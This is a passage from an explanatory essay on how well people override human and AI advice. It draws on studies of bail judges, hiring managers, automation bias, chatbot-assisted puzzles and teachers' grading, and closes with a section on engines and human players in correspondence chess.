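By this calculation, even someone who never accepts wrong advice must accept about 88% of correct opposing advice (a hit rate of 0.88) to match the accuracy of always following the advisor. Someone who accepts 20% of wrong advice must accept about 90% of correct advice.

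Berger and colleagues also use the two rates to separate the ability to discriminate from the general tendency to accept or reject advice:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 if someone accepts correct and wrong advice equally often. The general tendency is c, which is positive if they lean towards rejecting advice and negative if they lean towards accepting it. Someone who accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice has a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so they discriminate weakly and clearly lean towards rejecting advice.

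The next table shows how changing each quantity affects the same person. Each of the last three rows uses the value of c that gives the highest accuracy for that row's level of discrimination.

| d′ | c | Correct opposing advice accepted | Wrong opposing advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 79.0% |
| 0.43 | 0 | 58% | 42% | 85.2% |
| 1 | −2.10 | 99.5% | 94% | 95.1% |
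| 2 | −1.05 | 98% | 52% | 96.1% |
| 3 | −0.70 | 99% | 21% | 97.4% |

Someone with weak discrimination should almost never override such a good advisor. Even with a d′ of 2, the best policy accepts about half of the wrong answers, because a stricter one would reject too many correct ones. Most of the possible improvement comes from overriding less, which raises accuracy from 79% to about 95%. Very good discrimination adds only about two more points.

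### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues took their rates from ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For some datasets, they had to infer the rates by comparing a group that had advice with one that didn't. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI systems were right on 77% of cases on average. People who reject most advice will also reject most wrong advice, so rejecting 80% of wrong opposing advice doesn't by itself show good judgement.

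The researchers propose an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them. Each person only has to answer the original question, not judge whether the advice is good.

To test the method, the researchers combined answers that people had already given without advice. The method was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. When the AI correctly disagreed with the first person, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice when they received it. But when the AI was wrong to disagree, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people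 who received advice. The method did better overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

These averages imply that people would be right on roughly 74% of cases with advice and 77% with the tie-breaker, which is about as accurate as the AI systems were alone. The method can still be much less accurate than a very good advisor. With the 70% person, the 95% advisor and a tie-breaker who is also right 70% of the time, it is right on 89% of questions. Matching the advisor's 95% would require a tie-breaker who is right on 89% of the disputed questions.

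It also takes more labour, since 20% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a second person to break the tie. The method did 1 to 3.3 points worse than giving the first person advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants, but 5.6 to 17 points better when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. An organisation could therefore save its most accurate people for the disputed cases.

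The researchers made 16 further comparisons with advice that came with explanations or other extra information. The tie-breaker method was more accurate in 11, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all involved detecting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right on only 51% of these reviews, while the AI was right on 87%. A tie-breaker who is barely better than chance will reject almost half of the AI's good corrections.

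### What happens when bail judges override

People in experiments may override advice carelessly because little depends on their answers. Bail judges make consequential decisions every day and often have information that the algorithm that advises them does not use. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

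The researchers first had to separate accuracy from leniency, because a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky but want to release more people. So they compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. They measured misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

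The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could then use the behavior of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people can improve on a generally superior advisor. The results were similar for other definitions of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

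The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Both groups had similar amounts of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To look for other differences, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests they also made good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, so whatever else influenced them seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

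In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That event was vivid but revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. A judge trying to recall a useful "broken leg" may therefore remember the most alarming case instead of the most relevant one.

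Judges may also follow or override an algorithm to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because they made leniency easier to defend if something went wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when public scrutiny was greater. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

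### Hiring managers and used-car prices

Hiring managers may know things about applicants that a test misses, since they can interview them. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and the researchers counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one.

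Many new workers left within months, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. Among managers in the same location with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Workers' stays were 6–7% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

To check whether these managers simply faced unusually weak green applicants, the researchers looked at applicants whom managers had passed over at first but hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than yellow ones hired ahead of them, but this estimate was less certain. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers either, since the researchers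 found no evidence that exceptions raised hourly output in the firms that recorded it.

This evidence is less direct than the bail study's. The researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may have followed a refusal by a better-rated applicant. The results held up when they looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, where such refusals should have led to fewer apparent exceptions. The findings describe managers' average results, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

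Researchers can count good and bad overrides directly in an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from an AI system. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

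Participants overrode correct advice from the AI on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by about two to one. They were right on about 64% of trials, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the AI. But if they had chosen their overrides at random, harmful ones would have outnumbered helpful ones by three to one, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. So they had some ability to spot bad advice, but not enough to justify overriding the AI on 30% of trials.

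Some participants also saw separate AI assessments based only on the photographs or only on the technical details. This made them accept more of the advice, both correct and wrong. Their accuracy rose slightly because most of the advice was right, but the extra assessments did not help them identify the errors.

### Whether a pair can beat its better member

People who get help from a machine often do better than people working alone, but doing better than the machine alone is harder. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone. Combinations tended to beat the better partner when that was the human and fall short when it was the AI. The signal detection model would predict this, since overrides do more harm when the advisor is much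 better than the person.

There are exceptions besides the best bail judges. Research in child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides of an algorithm can improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they judged the statement correctly 62% of the time. They could search the web, while the AI, a version of GPT-4o, could not, so they often had extra information. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than if they had followed it.

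Across all the statements, people with the AI's advice were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%). The researchers predicted that accuracy would rise to 75.1% if the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, and a second experiment broadly confirmed this. Hiding the AI's estimates in the cases left to people lowered predicted accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from people weighing the AI's advice.

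This arrangement depends on the AI's confidence being informative, since otherwise it is hard to know which cases to give to people. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the AI's probabilities so that, for example, statements given a 70% chance of being true were true about 70% of the time.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found this problem with a wider set of questions. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks ranging from expert-level science to spotting deception. For each question, they used both sides' confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the one most people had given. This method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

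The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even overruling it on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to just about 78%. Those questions were also hard to identify, because the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

The researchers then gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant change, when the AI was wrong. As with the used cars, people gained mainly by accepting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

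People may have less to add as machines improve. In the 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task. The best arrangement would still leave some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers did not test people with the newer model, so their estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

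## Accepting wrong answers from a trusted machine

Someone who rarely overrules a good advisor will accept its mistakes along with its correct answers. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed, and they have two terms for it. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than better evidence that is available. A driver who stops reading road signs because the satnav is usually right is complacent. A driver who sees a "no entry" sign but follows the satnav past it shows automation bias. The two often occur together, and researchers don't always separate them.

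### An early flight simulator experiment

Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map could not.

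The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly. The unaided figure for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
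| Aid's instruction wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Missing an event because the aid gave no alert is an error of omission and a sign of complacency. Following a wrong instruction is harder to interpret. The experiment doesn't show whether students who made this error, called an error of commission, failed to check the gauges or checked them and obeyed the aid anyway.

The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, having a partner help watch the instruments made no difference.

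Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, describe what seems to be the same experiment and report that the unaided students did better. The unaided students did better on the 12 events where the aid failed, but students with the aid did better over all 100. Those with the aid scored 88.7, almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying it every time.

### Puzzles and an unreliable chatbot

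Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

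People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

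Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the experiment measured only people's answers, so someone who thought hard and still agreed with the chatbot would count as having surrendered. The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also describe AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that this theory faces significant challenges, but the accuracy figures don't depend on it.

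The same figures show how good a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the experiment, then

accuracy with the chatbot = 31.5% + 39.5% × p

This exceeds the unaided 45.8% once p is above 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69% of the puzzles, whereas someone who always followed it would solve 95%. Most of that gap comes from the puzzles on which people never consulted it. So this experiment, famous for over-reliance, also involved a good deal of under-reliance, though people might consult a chatbot more often after seeing it do well.

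In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones (92% against 88%). So people could tell right answers from wrong ones better than they usually bothered to. The feedback may also have taught them how often the chatbot was wrong, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the money. A warning may also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received one reported noticing errors, against 82% of those who didn't.

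### Questions chosen to defeat the AI

People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some could see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

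In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers (including blanks) fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it. Across three other experiments, among people with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Even when the AI's answers appeared automatically, without people asking for help, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

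Another of the experiments, with 843 people, shows what replaced the missing "I don't know" answers. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The "wrong" column is the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 28% | 32% | 40% |
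| AI, unpaid | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, paid | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, paid | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With these payments, answering makes sense only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while those with it lost about 6 cents. Payment made people consult the AI less and improved their accuracy, but only slightly.

The fall in correct answers shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have given up a correct answer, or never looked for one they could have found. But the experiments provide little evidence about how much an AI like this would harm people overall, because any advisor looks harmful if a researcher keeps only the questions it gets wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of questions, and on the other 5% it reduces people's accuracy by 18 percentage points, as it did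 here. Its errors would lower people's overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. Its correct answers would offset that by raising accuracy by only about one point on the questions it gets right.

When an AI is usually right, people can also sensibly say "I don't know" far less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to such an AI. Their participants had no record of this model's accuracy and may have judged it by other chatbots. That would have been a reasonable guess, since three leading models from 2026 often got these questions right, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The participants' mistake was to trust the AI about as much on obscure visual details as one might on well-documented facts.

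### Teachers and harsh grades

Wrong AI output can mislead professionals too, as experiments with doctors have shown. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong grade. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others', who had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told the teachers that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own.

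When the proposed grade was harsh, teachers' own grades were off by 1.38 points on average if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. The AI label increased their error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the groups of teachers. When the proposed grade was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

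The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. However, the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness from an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the grade was harsh, although the difference was smaller than for lenient grades. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

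The label had a modest effect compared with the proposed grade. Teachers had the information to work out the right answer but corrected only about half of a three-point error, regardless of who they thought had made it.

### Why the same people ignore good advice

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people gave advice too little weight, partly because of how researchers choose the advice. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can measure only over-reliance. The same people can also make both mistakes. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct advice but accepted most of its wrong advice.

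Counts of over-reliance can also include mistakes that people would have made anyway. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective. The AI judged 80% of the examples correctly. The table shows how often people were wrong when they worked alone and when they saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

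| | Tutors wrong | Others wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: working alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right: seeing its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| AI wrong: working alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong: seeing its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The examples the AI got wrong were hard for people too. More than half of the non-tutors were wrong on such examples without the AI, so the three-quarters figure in the last row overstates how many of them over-relied on it.

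In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts than non-tutors did and accepted fewer of its wrong ones. Overall, the tutors were slightly less accurate (71.2% against 74.7%), and both groups would have done better by always following the AI. The two groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy when working alone, so greater skill can't explain the tutors' resistance. They may have felt more expert, but nobody measured that, and they were also 17 years younger on average. Among the Greek teachers, by contrast, the better-educated ones seemed to defer more to harsh AI grades.

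The experiments also differ in whether people answered before seeing the advice. The Lebanese chess players wrote down their answers first and adopted the master's in only about 40% of disagreements. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't have to answer first. Even if everyone who would have solved a puzzle unaided also followed the chatbot's correct answer, the others must have adopted it about 87% of the time to produce the 92.7% average. This estimate assumes that people consulted the chatbot on typical puzzles, but they may have consulted it mainly when they were stuck. A correct solution to one of these puzzles is also easier to recognise than a correct assessment of a chess position.

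People can resist advice without first writing down their own answer, though. Chen and colleagues' participants saw the AI's verdict straight away, yet its correct verdicts prevented only about 18% of the tutors' errors and 40% of the other participants'. They probably formed their own opinions anyway, since judging a line of praise takes only a few seconds. People seem to resist advice when they have a view of their own to defend. The calorie experiment supports this, since people who didn't know which food they were judging weighted other people's estimates more evenly.

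Laziness can lead people to reject good advice or to accept bad advice. People who already have an answer find it easiest to keep it, while those facing an obscure question with a chatbot's answer on the screen find it easiest to copy that. Laziness isn't the only cause, because the Greek teachers made mistakes even though they had a checklist that made the right grade easy to work out.

Fluent explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is good. When Chen and colleagues added a written explanation to the AI's verdict, tutors accepted more wrong verdicts (75% instead of 66%) and rejected fewer correct ones (16% instead of 21%). Non-tutors' responses changed in the same way, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. But people also accept bad advice without a persuasive explanation. The flight simulator's aid gave only brief messages, and students followed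 about two thirds of its wrong instructions.

The best-supported of these explanations is that people lack a view of their own. But none of the experiments tested all the explanations together, and the tasks differ so much that comparisons between them are only suggestive.

### When rare errors are an acceptable price

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Whether it is depends on what the errors cost as well as how common they are. Let q be the chance that the advisor is right when the two disagree. It is worth accepting the advice if

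(1 − q) × cost of accepting wrong advice < q × cost of rejecting correct advice

In the earlier example, where the person is right 70% of the time and the advisor 95%, q was 0.89. The person should therefore defer unless accepting wrong advice is more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

Suppose an inspection program reports that a gas pipe is sound, but an engineer thinks it leaks, and there is an 89% chance that the program is right. If an unnecessary repair costs £100, the engineer should order one as long as a missed leak would cost more than about £810. If the program reports a leak and the engineer doubts it, the engineer should accept the report. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a person can sensibly overrule a better advisor only to guard against the worse error.

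People who have no opinion of their own have to decide whether to check the advisor's answer. Suppose the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and each error costs £200. A check saves £5 on average (0.05 × 0.5 × £200), so it isn't worth ten minutes of a professional's time. If each error costs £20,000, a check saves £500. These sums assume that checking never leads someone to reject correct advice, but the evidence on overrides gives little reason to expect that.

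Errors can also do more damage when many people share them. If 1,000 people consult separate advisors that are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently, about 50 people will get bad advice on any given question. If they all consult the same advisor, all 1,000 will get bad advice on one question in 20, and none will on the rest. The average number of errors is the same, but sharing one advisor is worse when simultaneous errors do disproportionate harm, as when many investors sell the same asset at once, or when people rely on each other to notice mistakes.

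Investing shows early signs of this. Powell's *Cognitive surrender* reports research finding that private investors increasingly traded in the same direction after the release of ChatGPT. Another study found that portfolios suggested by three different chatbots carried similar risks, such as too much money in one region or industry, so people's errors may not be independent even if they use different chatbots. Neither finding shows that any individual investor was wrong to take the advice. Each person may do better by consulting the best system even if the group would be safer with more variety, and individuals have little reason to accept worse advice for the group's sake.

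An advisor's record is also a poor guide to cases unlike those it was tested on. As with the children's X-rays, a person who is better at such cases and can recognise them should decide them alone. A person who can't recognise them may still do better by always following the advisor than by ignoring it. Suppose the 95% advisor is right on only 40% of unfamiliar cases, while the person is still right on 70%. Ignoring the advisor would be better only if unfamiliar cases made up more than about 45% of the total.

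A user might have recognised the film questions as ones the AI could get wrong. A language model learns mostly from text, and few people write about the colour of a cartoon turtle. A user who asked how the AI could know the colour would have had a reason to doubt its answer, even without knowing the film.

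## Chess after engines surpassed the best players

Chess players have had a superhuman advisor for longer than almost anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade chess programs, called engines, were beating the best players on ordinary computers too. An engine can assess any position and give the best move it finds, so anyone with a phone can now get better advice than any human could give. For some years people could still improve on engines' advice, and their experience since then shows why an engine's best move is not always the best one to recommend.

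### Kasparov's law and the freestyle tournaments

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a six-game match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult an engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

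From 2005 to 2008, people could enter a series of "freestyle" tournaments with any combination of players and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats both a strong machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process, a claim now known as Kasparov's law.

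One tournament is weak evidence for a law, but *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis by the University at Buffalo computer scientist Kenneth Regan, provides broader evidence. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves in 850 freestyle performances and 849 performances by computers playing alone in the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places.

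Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking of how often competitors chose Stockfish's preferred move. They kept their lead even when Regan added computer games from the next five years. But they took slightly less than half of the top places for average error, which measures how much worse a competitor's moves were, on average, than the best ones. The teams may have found the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they missed it. They could also run several engines at once, so some of their advantage may have come from extra machines.

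The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that people on human-computer teams mostly chose which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and seldom added their own chess judgement. Engines then became so strong that these choices stopped helping. Software can now make the choice too. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of the company's chess program, AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

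Kasparov's law was a reasonable conclusion in 2005, when engines had weaknesses that a careful person could work around. But a good process doesn't have to involve a person, and the law is no reason to expect that human help will keep improving machines as they get stronger.

### Moves beyond the engines' reach

Human guidance seems to have lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so all the top players use them. The American player Jon Edwards won the ICCF's 32nd world championship in 2022 and has described what he added to his computers' analysis.

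Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. Engines of the time recommended castling, which kept White a pawn ahead but let Black set up a blockade that made the extra pawn useless. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame, although the win was too far ahead for the engines to find.

In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Jon Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected because Black could trap a knight a few moves later. But if Black trapped the knight, White could win with a bishop sacrifice. According to *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), engines still rejected the bishop move after days of analysis, but confirmed that White was winning once Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice. Lobanov saw the sacrifice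 coming and avoided it, but Edwards still won.

Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew where the engine should search. He gave it a line it had discarded too early and reran the analysis, rather than overruling it on a feeling. Similarly, the client in the earlier example should tell the statistician about the faulty test machine and ask for a new answer.

Such moves have become much harder to find since engines began to use neural networks. Older engines assessed positions using rules written by people, and searched enormous numbers of moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Leela, a public program using the same approach, soon followed, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. A network that evaluates positions well can identify a promising one without searching all the way to the win. When Edwards checked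 his old games with these engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

Jon Edwards, the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion, thinks people can still contribute long-term plans in positions where the pawns are locked. In an interview, he called computers "miserable planners" (Carter, 2023, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*). His main example is a game against Sergey Osipov in the world final. Edwards wanted to force one of Black's pawns to advance three squares, which he believed would give him a simple win. He ran his computers for five days or more on each move, but they rated a dozen or so moves as equally good and did not find the plan. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves, so it is weak evidence that such plans still win.

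Edwards is also describing his own achievement, and some of his account suggests that the machines matter more than he acknowledges. He blames the Russian team's poor results in one competition mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers.

### What the draws can and can't show

The next table shows how often games in correspondence finals produced a winner. The first three rows come from counting the wins in ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. The figures for the 32nd final come from the results printed with Edwards's article. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) gives the figures for the 33rd, and Tani's 2026 report of the same title describes the 34th, which was still under way in August 2026. The last column leaves out wins that came from defaults, apparent forfeits,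 a clerical error or a player's death.

| Final | Started | Games finished | All wins | Wins through play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 2003 | 105 | 34 | 34 (32%) |
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 35 | 32 (24%) |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | 13 (10%) |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 | 3 (2%) |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 10 | 0 |
| 34th | 2024 | 54% of 105 | 0 | 0 |

In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) noted that he seemed to have forfeited nearly all his games, because they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. One of Edwards's two wins came against him, and the other came from another opponent's blunder, apparently a mistake in entering the move. The column counted only one ordinary win among the remaining games, but the results table shows three.

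All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players who drew all their other games shared the title. Three players had already shared the 31st title, according to a list kept by CCLA, the American correspondence chess league.

Most of the fall in wins came before neural-network engines, so they can explain only the last part of it. Only 10% of games in the final that began in 2015 had a winner, down from 32% in the final that began in 2003. Stronger engines of the older kind, better databases and more careful preparation had already made losing rare.

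The players may still contribute something despite the draws. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, so once both can avoid losing mistakes, more skill doesn't change the score. A careful player might also be saving positions that an engine left to itself would lose. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that anyone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop. The finals can't show whether the players help because no unaided engines took part.

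Some players won repeatedly before the newest engines arrived. Dronov won the finals that began in 2007, 2011 and 2015, which is hard to attribute to luck. But better computers or opening preparation could explain his success just as well as better chess judgement.

A fairer test would match engines alone against people using the same engines and computers. It could start from unbalanced positions, as the main competition between engines does to avoid frequent draws. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Nickel describes another way to distinguish players when about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. In a trial tournament that began in November 2025, a draw can score 3–1 in favour of the side that finishes with more material. This might reveal differences between players, but it wouldn't separate the players' contributions from those of their computers.

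People probably still added strength to engines in the mid-2000s, and an expert could sometimes do so as late as 2017. Since about 2020, any human contribution has had almost no visible effect on results at the highest level.

### When the engine's best move is bad advice

Correspondence players can consult an engine before every move, but a player who gets advice only once has to finish the game alone, so the best move depends on what that player will do next. The Lebanese players who saw a master's answers didn't face this problem because they only had to assess positions. Neither did the players in Deception Chess, whose advisors stayed for the whole game.

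Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each possible move, *a*, then has two values:

- V\*(*a*) is the expected score after the move if both sides go on to play perfectly.
- Vʰ(*a*) is the expected score if the game continues at the player's own level.

An engine searches for the move with the highest V\*, but a player who must continue alone should want the one with the highest Vʰ. In this invented example, move A wins by force if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. The player has a 70% chance of finding each one, so the chance of finding all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Move B leads to a simpler position that is a draw with perfect play, but the player scores 0.6 on average from there against similar opponents.

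| | Value with perfect play | Value with the player's own play |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Move B | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The engine would recommend move A, but the player should choose move B, because after A the player would have to find the next five moves alone. If the engine will also supply those moves, A becomes the better choice.

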